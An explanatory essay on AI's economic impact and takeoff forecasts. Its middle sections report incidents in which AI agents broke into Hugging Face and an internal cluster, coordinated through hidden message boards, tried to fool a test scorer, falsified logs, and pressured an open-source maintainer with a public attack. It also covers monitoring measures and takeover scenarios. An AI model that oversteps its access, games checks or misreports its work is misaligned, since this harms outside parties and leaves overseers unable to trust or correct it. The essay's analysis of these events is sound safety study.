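|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% | 0.07% |
| 20% | 14.4% | 2.9% | 0.3% |
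| 20% | 40% | 8% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 2.9% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 18% |

The third row assumes that firms use AI for everything in Acemoglu's exposed 20% and save as much as in one of the best-known writing experiments. An extra 0.8% a year would make for a very good decade of productivity growth, but it is far below the 20–30% growth that some researchers use to define transformative AI. Only the last row comes close to that range, once ordinary growth of about 3% is added. That row assumes AI does nearly all the work in nearly the whole economy at a tenth of the cost.

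Someone can think Acemoglu's inputs are several times too low and still agree with him that AI like today's won't transform the economy.

### What the estimate leaves out

Acemoglu's calculation covers existing tasks that become cheaper, but not new products. A similar calculation in 1990 might have estimated how much the internet would save on postage but missed online shopping. Acemoglu also worried about manipulative new products that make money without making people better off.

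Faster research is probably the biggest omission. A one-time cost saving raises output once, but better research can raise the growth rate. If AI increased annual productivity growth from 1% to 1.5%, output would be about 5% higher after ten years, more than seven times Acemoglu's figure of 0.66%. Karnofsky expected the next stage to begin with research.

The estimate also takes the abilities of AI more or less as given. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* makes this point about low estimates generally, and attributes most of the gap between low and high estimates to AGI, which AI researchers tend to expect and most economists don't. Acemoglu's forecast covers the ten years to about 2034, but it is based on what firms would do with the models of 2023, which they had already replaced by 2026.

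### Tasks that AI can't do yet

Better models might still have a surprisingly small effect if some necessary work stays slow. For example, if AI can design a drug in a day but the clinical trials take six years, patients still wait more than six years. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, calls the slow parts weak links. He explained the idea with Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017).

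In the extreme case, the economy needs every task in fixed proportions. If AI makes a share *s* of the work free and the people who did it move to the remaining tasks, output becomes 1 / (1 − *s*) times what it was.

| Share of work AI does for free | Output, starting from 1 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 99% | 100 |

The tasks AI can't do limit total output, so its effects are small at first but would become enormous if it came close to doing all work. If AI did half of all work for free, output would only double, which is about 7% growth a year when spread over ten years. Going from 90% to 99% would multiply output by ten, because the share of work left would fall from 10% to 1%.

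The table overstates the gains from workers changing jobs. A programmer can't become a surgeon in a year, and adding workers doesn't remove some limits, such as the supply of electricity. The table also understates how much people can replace expensive methods with cheaper ones, for example by running a simulation instead of an experiment. Much of the disagreement among economists about AI is over the size of these effects.

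Weak links also make productivity gains hard to see in economic statistics. American farming became much more productive over the last century, but its share of GDP fell to about 1% because people didn't want to eat ten times as much. If AI makes programming nearly free, programming could also become a smaller part of the economy even as people use far more of it.

### Electric factories and the J-curve

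People who expect larger gains from AI later often point to electricity. The first American power stations opened in the early 1880s, but factories got a large productivity gain from electricity only in the 1920s, as the economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990).

In a factory of the 1880s, a big steam engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts connected the shaft to every machine. The machines had to stand near the shaft, so factories had several cramped floors. If one belt broke, a whole section might stop. The first owners to buy electric motors mostly put one large motor where the steam engine had been and changed nothing else, which saved some coal.

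The larger gain came from giving each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order the work passed through them, in a light single-story building, and workers could switch one machine off without stopping the others. But this required a new building and engineers who knew how to design one, and owners didn't want to scrap factories that still worked.

AI has some advantages over electricity. Appel and colleagues note that it runs on computers firms already have and that people can use it by typing. It also reached in two years a level of use that took the internet about five. Reorganizing firms around it may still be slow. Appel and colleagues found that complicated uses depend on giving the model the right information, which some firms can't do until they have cleaned up their records and changed how departments work together. Software companies whose reviewers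 can't keep up with AI's code have also adopted a new technology without reorganizing the work around it, like factories that installed electric motors but kept their old shafts.

Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson showed in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) how such reorganization can distort productivity statistics. Suppose a firm with 100 employees makes 100 units a year. For one year, it assigns ten of them to redesign its procedures around AI, so it makes only 90 units. The new procedures are valuable, but the firm doesn't sell them and statisticians mostly don't count them, so productivity seems to fall by 10%.

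The next year all 100 employees go back to work and make 115 units. Productivity seems to jump by 28%, but it is only 15% above where it started. Some of the gain is also the return on work that nobody counted. Official productivity is too low at first and too high later, which gives the curve its J shape. For computers and software, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that true productivity in 2017 was about 16% higher than the official figures.

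The J-curve can hide only a limited amount of growth. For it to hide one percentage point a year for three years, uncounted work on reorganization would have to increase by 1% of total output each year, reaching 3% in the third. In the United States, 3% of output is roughly the full-time work of five million people. Some reorganization on this scale could go unnoticed, since it happens in thousands of ordinary meetings, but surveys show most firms using AI for a few minor tasks, which doesn't suggest that much reorganization.

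### Telling a delayed gain from a small one

People can use both the comparison with electricity and the J-curve to explain away any disappointing result. If AI hasn't raised productivity after four years, someone can always say that electricity took forty. The two views do lead to different predictions, though.

| Observation | If the gain is delayed | If the gain is small |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that reorganized early | They pull further ahead of similar firms each year | They gain a little once and then stop |
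| Industries that use AI most | Their productivity speeds up first | They grow about as fast as before |
| Total factor productivity after data-center spending levels off | It keeps growing faster | It returns to its old rate |
| Hours of AI use per worker | They keep rising after most firms have AI | They settle at a few hours a week |

The first row is the most useful because researchers don't have to wait for economy-wide effects. They could already follow the minority of firms that say they have fully integrated AI. They would need to compare these firms with others that were doing equally well beforehand, because well-run firms probably adopt AI sooner and would have grown faster anyway.

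Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by an average of 1.4% over the next three years and to cut employment by 0.7%. If executives still report almost no effect in early 2029, after several more generations of models, it will be much less plausible that the gains are merely delayed. If the forecast is right, AI will have added almost half a percentage point a year to productivity growth, about seven times the rate Acemoglu estimated, and the economy will still be growing at an ordinary pace.

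## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion and what AI agents aim for

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to. These agents could work for days, cooperate, and take control of other people's computers, so they are a much harder test of Karnofsky's claim about ambitious aims than a customer service system or a forgetful shop manager.

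### The break-in and the response

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each task identifies a software flaw that the agent has to use to retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work alone and without internet access. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use.

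Most of these dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026):

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | During training, an agent leaves the first known message for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices such messages and forbidden internet access |
| July 4–5 | Heavy agent activity causes an outage, and OpenAI's security team investigates |
| July 7–8 | OpenAI restarts its tests, and agents set up a new message board |
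| July 11 | Hundreds of agents attack Hugging Face |
| July 13 | Hugging Face shuts the agents out |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who is behind it |
| July 19–20 | A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and it connects them to the attack |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role |

Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). It also reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The agents obtained a limited amount of private data.

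OpenAI took nine days to discover that its own agents had carried out the attack. By then, agents had also gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. The alert that exposed them concerned OpenAI's systems, not Hugging Face's. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several earlier signs and failed to act on them. The people who handled the outage in early July didn't know about the messages another team had seen in May.

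OpenAI locked away the research model, paused some reinforcement learning and delayed its largest planned training run. It now requires automatic monitoring of agents' written reasoning whenever it gives tools to a model at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol in training or testing. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should stop the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That probably overstates how well the monitoring works, because OpenAI had improved it using what it learned from this incident.

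### What the agents were after

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and chains of thought. A chain of thought is the working text that a model produces before it acts. The three had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour and label the reasons each one seemed to have.

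| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the test's scorer or get access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| To explore in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| To follow another agent's assignment | 25 |
| To reset the software they were supposed to hack | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

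The scorer was the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or earlier attempts were the main motive for about 30%.

The agents' interest in the scorer is odd, because they already had the answers. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that within four hours they had developed a cheat that worked for every task. But some agents had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They spent days looking for a way to fool this check. OpenAI had never switched it on, so the agents could have earned full marks by submitting the flags they had.

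METR didn't have time to check the table's categories carefully. It used GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, so one of the models involved in the attack helped investigate it. METR noticed that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, which could make the agents' motives look more innocent than they were.

Even so, there are good reasons to accept the general picture. The agents wrote openly about cheating and forging records, apparently without expecting the scorer to read their reasoning. Hugging Face reached a similar conclusion from its own investigation. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical account, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

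### A limited aim that the agents couldn't reach

Several facts suggest that most of the agents were only trying to pass a test, which is a limited aim. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. If the agents had been seeking power in general, the difficulty of their tasks should have mattered much less. However, agents that solved their tasks quickly had less time to find the board, which could explain part of the difference.

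The agents also lost interest when the attack didn't help with the test. One of the most active coordinators hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the software the agents were supposed to hack. When other agents found no connection, it seemed to lose interest.

The agents' deception was also aimed mostly at the scorer. At least 20% of the agents METR studied showed clear interest in altering the records of their actions, and about 7% falsified small parts of those records in experiments. METR found very little reasoning about how to avoid detection by people. But the agents did give harmful files innocent descriptions, and none tried to alert a human, though a few considered it.

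Some agents, however, gave up their own chance of passing to help the others. They ran experiments that could ruin their own attempts, sometimes after other agents pressed them to. One agent with a very large remaining budget agreed to end its run early because the result might be useful to the group. OpenAI found that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the "collective".

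Karnofsky expected systems with ambitious aims to collect resources because they might be useful for almost anything. OpenAI has a more ordinary explanation for the cooperation. It had trained some agents to work together on shared tasks, and it believes this habit carried over to agents that were supposed to work alone. That seems plausible, but it also means that messages from other agents can change an agent's aim during a task.

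The impossible tasks probably explain most of the rest. An agent with an impossible task is never finished, unlike Karnofsky's television assistant, so another password or server might always help. It may behave much like an agent with an open-ended aim until its budget runs out. The evidence fits a limited aim pursued by harmful means better than it fits an ambitious aim.

### Evidence that would separate the two explanations

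The most direct experiment would be to run an isolated copy of the July test, tell an agent in the middle of an attack that it had passed, and leave all its access in place. If it aimed only to pass, it should stop. If it kept hiding its access or looking for more, the case for a larger aim would be much stronger. Nobody could observe this in July, because most of the agents doubted that the answers they had would count.

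Researchers could also give the same model tasks it can solve while leaving the message board and the stolen credentials within reach. An agent that aims only for a good score has little reason to use them. But OpenAI deactivated the research model after the incident, so METR couldn't run either experiment.

The agents' reasoning between July 13 and July 19 would also be useful. They gained administrator access inside OpenAI during those days, but METR's investigation covered events only up to July 13. If the later agents were still trying to fool the scorer, one limited aim could explain both intrusions. That explanation would be harder to defend if they had stopped mentioning any test and only wanted to keep their access.

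OpenAI's experiments since the incident reveal less than they seem to about what its models aim for. The company found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. That is good news for customers, but an agent with an ambitious aim might also behave better where it expected to be watched.

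The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents and investigate how training and deployment produced the motives behind the most serious ones. Such investigations would help more than another description of the damage, because an agent that steals credentials to pass a test leaves the same traces on a server as one that steals them to keep power.

### Other incidents in 2026

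The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar problem two weeks later. On July 28 it noticed unusual data transfers out of its systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. Agents had taken 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 test runs (about 8%). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. All 19 failed, and AISI knew of no harm outside the test, according to the technical report that Willison (2026) quotes.

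According to its *Incident Report*, AISI had given the agents internet access on purpose and disabled some of their safety filters. Out-Law reports that it hadn't told them what they were forbidden to do online. This makes the behavior somewhat less surprising, although a person taking a hacking exam would probably know not to attack strangers. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* says AISI saw possible signs of new kinds of deception and hadn't expected the agents' actions to be so severe.

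Anthropic has reported similar incidents, in which agents escaped their isolated test environments to cheat on tasks, according to a METR post that The Decoder summarizes. An agent's motive is harder to judge when a test is badly set up or its limits are unclear, because the agent could mistake a real company for a practice target.

The OpenAI agents don't have this excuse. Their instructions allowed only one way to solve each task, and they often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside it. One agent reasoned, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." A few refused to take part, and another blocked a plan to email a dataset's owner under false pretenses, so the agents could recognize some limits. More than 90% of the agents that had used the message board for at least four hours beforehand joined the attack.

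The OpenAI and AISI incidents happened during tests, but Anthropic (2026) describes one that happened outside a test. An autonomous agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts, and a volunteer maintainer rejected it. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind, even though its aim was only to get the code accepted.

### Whether long tasks make failures less consistent

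A system with a dangerous aim would have to pursue it fairly consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether AI models fail in a consistent way by giving them the same tasks many times, usually at least 30. They divided each model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the part of the error that repeats, such as choosing the same wrong answer every time. Variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. The paper calls variance as a share of total error "error-incoherence".

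For example, suppose a coding agent passes half of its tests on average. If it always fails the same half, its failures are systematic and its incoherence is 0%. If it fails at random, with a 50% chance of passing each test, the total error is 0.5 and the variance is 0.25, so its incoherence is 50%.

The models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models of different sizes. The tasks included answering questions about science, general knowledge and AI safety, and fixing software bugs. When the models reasoned longer or took more actions, their failures became less consistent. Longer tasks are usually harder, so Hägele and colleagues also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate as the short ones but still substantially less consistent.

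Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models got larger, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that added size helped them learn the goal more than it helped them pursue it steadily.

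These results support Karnofsky's doubts that early systems would have ambitious aims. An agent that makes different mistakes on every attempt is more likely to cause accidents than to carry out a secret plan for months. The café manager that kept reordering supplies is a good example.

The July incident shows the limits of this reassurance. An agent's behavior can be scored as 1 if it joined the attack and 0 if it didn't, where 0 is what OpenAI wanted. If 90% joined, the total error is 0.9, bias² is 0.81 and the variance is 0.09, so the incoherence is only 10%. This calculation overstates how consistent the model was, because the agents influenced one another and many might not have attacked Hugging Face on their own. But agents that influence one another can still do a lot of damage.

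Hägele and colleagues also warned about a situation like the one in July. They worried that where training rewards the wrong thing, consistent errors could come to dominate as models improve. Their own tasks had clear correct answers and, as far as they could tell, rewarded the right thing. They found that averaging several answers reduces variance, but doubted this would help an agent that acts in the world, since it usually can't undo an action and try again. The July agents partly got around this by checking each other's work and keeping backups, though they also broke each other's programs and spread false theories.

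### Cheating learned in training

To find the origins of the behavior, OpenAI searched records from a training run that contributed to the research model. It found that agents increasingly looked for hidden files, examined evaluation code, probed the limits of their tools and sent each other unauthorized messages. In one case, an agent that had to recreate a software package broke into the testing system, copied the original and received a high reward. Training had therefore made some cheating more likely, which may have contributed to the behavior in July.

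This is a real-world example of the process Karnofsky described, in which training rewards any method that works, but it is weak evidence about the size of the effect. This is because OpenAI knew what it was looking for when it searched the records, and both kinds of behavior could have increased simply because the model was becoming more capable. A better test would train two copies of the same model, one on tasks that allow cheating and one on versions fixed to prevent it, and compare how they behave on unrelated work.

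If cheating leads only to more cheating, developers can prevent much of it by repairing tasks and rewarding agents that say a task is impossible, which OpenAI is now trying. If cheating also makes a model more willing to deceive people or sabotage work when it has nothing to gain, developers have to repair the tasks before training, because blocking individual tricks afterwards could leave that willingness in place. Most of the July agents' lies were meant to get a better score, which is some evidence that cheating leads only to more cheating.

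### Current assessments of the risk

METR had found the same general pattern before the Hugging Face incident. In a review covering February and March 2026, METR (2026) concluded that agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permission to finish the work or appear to have finished it. According to Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, METR documented 44 incidents in the review, and 16% of successful runs on the hardest tasks involved cheating. One agent wrote an attack program that erased itself after running, and another made a fake screenshot.

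The incident count can't show how common such behavior is, because nobody knows how many ordinary tasks agents completed over the same period. The 16% figure is more useful because it is a share of apparently successful results. If an employer received 100 such results on work that hard, about 16 would involve cheating, and those might be the most difficult to spot. METR gave little weight to artificial demonstrations of bad behavior, so its conclusion doesn't depend on researchers tricking a model into misbehaving.

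The review also found that agents inside AI companies often have permissions similar to those of human employees. An agent with this access has opportunities to do harm without breaking into any system. METR knew of no company with strict requirements for human oversight of its agents. Google reported that its staff use AI in almost all work that involves writing code.

OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot" and said today's models make a loss of control possible. It expects other companies' models, including ones anyone can download, to reach similar abilities soon. The warning is more credible because OpenAI was admitting to a failure that delayed its own research, though the company also has reasons to stress both the danger and its response.

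Neither OpenAI nor METR presents evidence that the July agents aimed to take power from people. OpenAI was also searching the transcripts for severe deception and had found nothing notable by the time METR finished its visits. METR couldn't rule out that its own searches had missed something subtler.

### How much of the 2023 claim still holds

Karnofsky's claim still holds for the kind of system he had in mind, such as a customer service agent that answers short questions. It also holds for single-purpose software, such as programs that read medical scans.

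Several of the conditions behind the claim no longer hold for general agents. These agents now do work that takes hours or days and often choose their own methods, and their developers reward results. The July agents reasoned at length, but incorrectly, about how OpenAI would judge them. Some could also gain real access to computers, which Karnofsky's customer service model could not. The agents still don't plan over the years he imagined for designing and selling a car, but they partly made up for their short runs by leaving notes for later agents.

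GPT-5.6 Sol is both a product that customers use and one of the models in the attack, so the line between deployed and laboratory systems isn't very sharp. The model's usual instructions and safeguards matter a lot. If they reduced serious overreach from one run in 1,000 to one in 100,000, a company that runs a million tasks would see about ten cases instead of 1,000. But a customer who connects the model to different software may not get the same protection.

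Karnofsky never said that an AI system needs an ambitious aim to do serious harm. The television assistant in his own example might deceive people to make a single purchase. He also wrote about individual systems, and his claim about early ones didn't address hundreds of agents that adopt each other's goals. In July 2026, about 700 agents attacked another company just to get a better score on a test, though most of them had probably had a passing answer for days.

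## Forecasts of how long the period lasts and how it ends

Most forecasts about the end of the period before transformative AI can't be tested until the period ends. But in 2021 one forecaster predicted the period itself year by year, and enough of those years have passed to grade the predictions.

### Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast

Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. He wrote the most plausible history of 2022 that he could, then treated it as true and wrote a history of 2023, and continued this way to 2026. He fully expected reality to diverge from his account quickly. He later founded the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress.

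In his story, the chatbots of 2022 are fun but erratic. In 2023, companies spend hundreds of millions of dollars to train a model and earn the money back within about a year, though most products built on the models don't work yet. By 2025, developers focus more on letting models run longer, in groups he calls "bureaucracies", than on making them bigger. In 2026, AI assistants finally do serious economic work and the stock market surges in response, but the world economy grows no faster than before.

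Collier (2026) went through the story with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. The grades below draw mainly on that interview.

| Claim | What happened | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue covers training costs within about a year (2023) | OpenAI's annual revenue rate passed $2 billion, and training a model cost upwards of $100 million | Right |
| Models run longer and in groups (2025) | Developers built models that reason at length and agents that call on other agents | Right |
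| Models learn to act as agents by playing games such as Diplomacy (2025) | Developers trained them on coding, math and web research | Wrong method |
| Assistants do lucrative work (2026) | Companies sell agents for programming and customer service | Right |
| World growth doesn't speed up (2026) | Growth is about 3% | Right |
| New factories ease the chip shortage (2024) | The shortage got worse | Wrong |
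| AI propaganda helps split the internet into separate territories (2026) | No such split happened | Mostly wrong |
| Chatbots talk about their feelings and desires (2026) | Companies train them to give different answers | Partly right |

The revenue claim is impressive for 2021, but it is weaker than it sounds, because a company can earn back the cost of training a model and still lose money. It also has to pay its staff, run the model for customers and train the next one.

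In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), an outside reader had already graded the forecasts for the first three years. By the yearly counts, 19 of 35 claims were completely right, nine were partly right or ambiguous, and seven were wrong. Seven of nine claims about 2022 were completely right, compared with seven of 16 about 2024. The exact counts don't mean much, because the reader spent about an hour on the grading and relied mostly on intuition. The reader also had the impression that Kokotajlo did better on technical details than on effects on society, and the table above shows a similar pattern.

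Kokotajlo expected people to ask chatbots about their feelings and opinions millions of times a day. In his story, the chatbots give inconsistent and embarrassing answers at first, so companies train them to answer consistently. He thought flat denials of having feelings would be less popular because users would find them boring, and that chatbots would instead talk about what they find painful, how unjust the system is, and their hopes for world peace.

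The denials did come first, and companies have since taken different approaches. Anthropic has put a lot of work into giving its model Claude a character, while Kokotajlo describes OpenAI's approach as closer to presenting its model as a tool. He told Collier that he had probably put too much weight on market forces. His account of the training is still a good reason not to rely on what a chatbot says about its own aims, because a model rewarded for a particular answer about its desires will learn to give that answer whether or not it has desires.

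In the story, AI systems also sometimes pursue the wrong goal, but only in obvious ways. For example, a company rewards a chatbot for long conversations, the chatbot blatantly stalls, and the company changes the reward. This closely resembles the early stage Karnofsky described two years later. Kokotajlo's account of 2026 includes nothing like the attack on Hugging Face, which was more alarming than the failures he imagined.

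He also began a chapter on 2027, in which AI takes over, but never finished it. He later complained that readers who thought powerful AI was more than 20 years away had found the published part plausible. Their reaction makes sense, because useful assistants and ordinary growth in 2026 are consistent with both a takeover in 2027 and decades of gradual change. His good record therefore shows that he understood the period well, but it is much weaker evidence of when the period will end.

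### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's major economic effects to take decades, as they explain in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so they don't mean that AI will stay unimportant.

Their argument separates progress in AI methods, such as a better language model, from the work of turning a method into a useful product and the time people take to adopt it. Suppose a new method takes one year to develop, a good product takes three more, and its spread through an industry takes another ten. If AI made the first step instantaneous, the whole process would shorten only from 14 years to 13.

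AI products take time to develop partly because mistakes in the real world can have serious consequences. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Developers of self-driving cars used a similar loop, in which better cars collected better data, but it took over two decades because they couldn't let the cars crash freely. Test results can also be misleading. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool had looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its accuracy in testing could partly depend on the doctor having already spotted the problem.

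Adoption adds a further delay because people have to change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

AI companies can adopt new models faster than other organizations. They can give a model to their own researchers the day it is ready, without first persuading a customer or a regulator, and the researchers' work is mostly digital and often easy to check. If AI makes AI research much faster, these companies could progress quickly while the rest of the economy is still going through procurement.

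Narayanan and Kapoor reply that their conclusion holds however fast methods improve, because the benefits and risks of AI come mainly from deployment. That seems right about most benefits, since a new drug helps nobody until doctors can prescribe it. But some risks seem to arise before deployment, since most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased research model.

### Slow takeoff

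Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects the period to end much more dramatically, though his view is called "slow takeoff". Takeoff is the change from AI having little influence on the world to its having overwhelming influence. In Christiano's definition of slow takeoff, which AI Impacts quotes, world output completes a four-year doubling before the first one-year doubling begins, and similarly doubles in eight years before it first doubles in two.

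An eight-year doubling means growth of 9% a year, and a four-year doubling means 19%. The world economy has not grown that fast in living memory. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had earlier used "slow takeoff" for a change that takes decades or centuries, close to the opposite of what Christiano describes.

Christiano's argument is mostly about competition. Before anyone can build an extremely powerful AI system, someone can build a slightly worse one that should be nearly as valuable. He argues that if a company could raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, another could have raised half as much six months earlier, trained a less powerful one that still transformed the world, and made enormous profits in the meantime.

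A reply to *a slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses a simple model in which AI can replace people completely, human output stays at 1, and AI output triples every year.

| Years from AI matching human output | AI output | Total output | Growth over the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| −3 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 2% |
| −2 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 7% |
| −1 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 20% |
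| 0 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| +1 | 3 | 4 | 100% |

Output almost doubles over the first four years, and a little ordinary growth in human output would complete the doubling. Output then doubles again in a single year. This counts as a slow takeoff because the four-year doubling comes first. But growth looks ordinary until two or three years before AI does half of everything. World growth of about 3% in 2026 is therefore only weak evidence against Christiano's view. It also means people might have very little time between noticing a change in the statistics and living in a transformed economy.

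Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), doubting that a system with 95% of the necessary technology has even 10% of the impact. Chimpanzees have nearly the same brains as humans, but they haven't got 10% of the way to the moon. Christiano answers that evolution never tried to make chimpanzees useful, while AI developers are trying very hard to make their systems useful. Yudkowsky thinks this doesn't address his objection, because humans show that a fairly small change in design can produce a huge range of abilities, whatever evolution was selecting for.

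Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagree about self-improvement. Christiano says that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it. Yudkowsky compares self-improvement to a nuclear reactor, in which each neutron releases others. If each neutron leads to an average of 0.999 new ones, the reaction dies out, with less than 0.01% of it left after 10,000 rounds. At an average of 1.001, it grows about 22,000-fold over the same number of rounds. By this analogy, a mediocre self-improver might come only days before a great one.

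Yudkowsky's most persuasive argument may be that regulation will slow the spread of weaker AI. He notes that people can already design a vaccine in a day and spend the rest of the time getting it approved, and he argues that if building more houses is illegal, it will be illegal for AI to build them too. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect weaker AI to spread slowly, but Yudkowsky expects that a system will eventually become powerful enough to ignore the rules.

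AI has improved more steadily since 2021 than Yudkowsky's comparison with chimpanzees would suggest, and companies have found buyers for each generation. But the economic boom that should accompany Christiano's slow takeoff hasn't started. Christiano himself put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

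Kokotajlo argues in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* that we should watch for when people lose most of their ability to influence how things go, rather than for economic growth, which might not speed up until years later. Europeans controlled the oceans and most of the Americas by 1700, but world growth did not pick up much until around 1850. Similarly, an AI system that costs $1 million a day to run would be far too expensive to replace office workers, but might be well worth the money to a political faction.

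He would call a takeoff slow if, before that point, there are smaller failures to learn from, widespread worry about AI, many different systems, several leading developers, and many strange events. By that standard, 2026 looks much like a slow takeoff. OpenAI itself called the Hugging Face incident a warning shot, and it happened in a year of ordinary growth.

### Davidson's model

In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Tom Davidson asks whether human-level AI will arrive suddenly or years after systems that are nearly as capable. He tries to estimate how long the last stretch takes, measuring from when AI could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could do all of them.

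Davidson measures progress in effective compute, which combines the amount of computing used in training with the quality of the algorithms. Halving the computing an algorithm needs for the same result counts the same as doubling the number of chips. According to Open Philanthropy, his best guess is that AI that can do every cognitive task needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI that can do 20% of them. He then simulates how fast the effective compute in the largest training run grows as companies invest more and AI takes over more of the research.

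The median estimate is three years. Effective compute would have to grow about 21.5-fold a year to increase 10,000-fold in that time. It would take four years at tenfold a year and more than six and a half at fourfold, so the three-year estimate depends heavily on very fast progress. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* reports that Davidson expects significantly superhuman AI within another year.

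The 10,000 is a guess, but even a gap of a million would take only about four and a half years to close at 21.5-fold a year. It would be a bigger problem for the model if AI lacked something other than compute. For example, extra chips don't give an AI café manager more customers to learn from. Davidson could answer that AI able to do half of all research might find ways to learn from much less experience. People learn to run cafés without thousands of attempts, so such methods are clearly possible. But nobody knows how much computing it would take to find them, and the three-year figure looks least reliable for messy work like this.

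It is also hard to tell whether the period Davidson forecasts has started. The best agent succeeds on 16% of freelance projects, but that figure doesn't measure the share of all cognitive tasks AI could do. Davidson counts tasks AI could do, even if companies don't yet use it for them, so actual use might lag years behind his measure.

### Forethought's three paths

The research group Forethought thinks people have neglected the question of what AI will transform first. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) sketches three possible paths.

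On the first path, which it calls a "silent intelligence explosion", AI has modest effects until a breakthrough lets AI systems improve AI very quickly. Extremely capable systems then arrive in a world much like today's, with the same institutions and little experience of anything similar. On the second path, a "turbocharged economy", AI agents do increasingly ambitious work in many industries. People get richer or lose their jobs, governments struggle to keep up, and society learns by trial and error how to handle autonomous AI before the intelligence explosion begins. On the third, "epistemics first", AI changes how people find information, make decisions and coordinate before it changes much else.

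On the silent path, the pre-transformative period could look uneventful until it ends. Forethought thinks people give this path too much attention, perhaps because it is easier to picture. It argues that current AI already seems nearly capable enough to bring about several large changes, that technology rarely advances in big jumps, and that people can adopt a product very quickly once it is good enough.

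Evidence from 2026 fits the silent path a little better than Forethought's argument would suggest. AI spread quickly through AI companies' own research, while American productivity grew no faster than it had since 2019. However, the years before a turbocharged economy could look the same, as the table of AI output shows. Kokotajlo's record is a reason for caution about the third path, since he expected the most change in the information environment and saw the least there. But Forethought has helpful tools in mind as well as propaganda, and one failed prediction about manipulation is little evidence about those tools.

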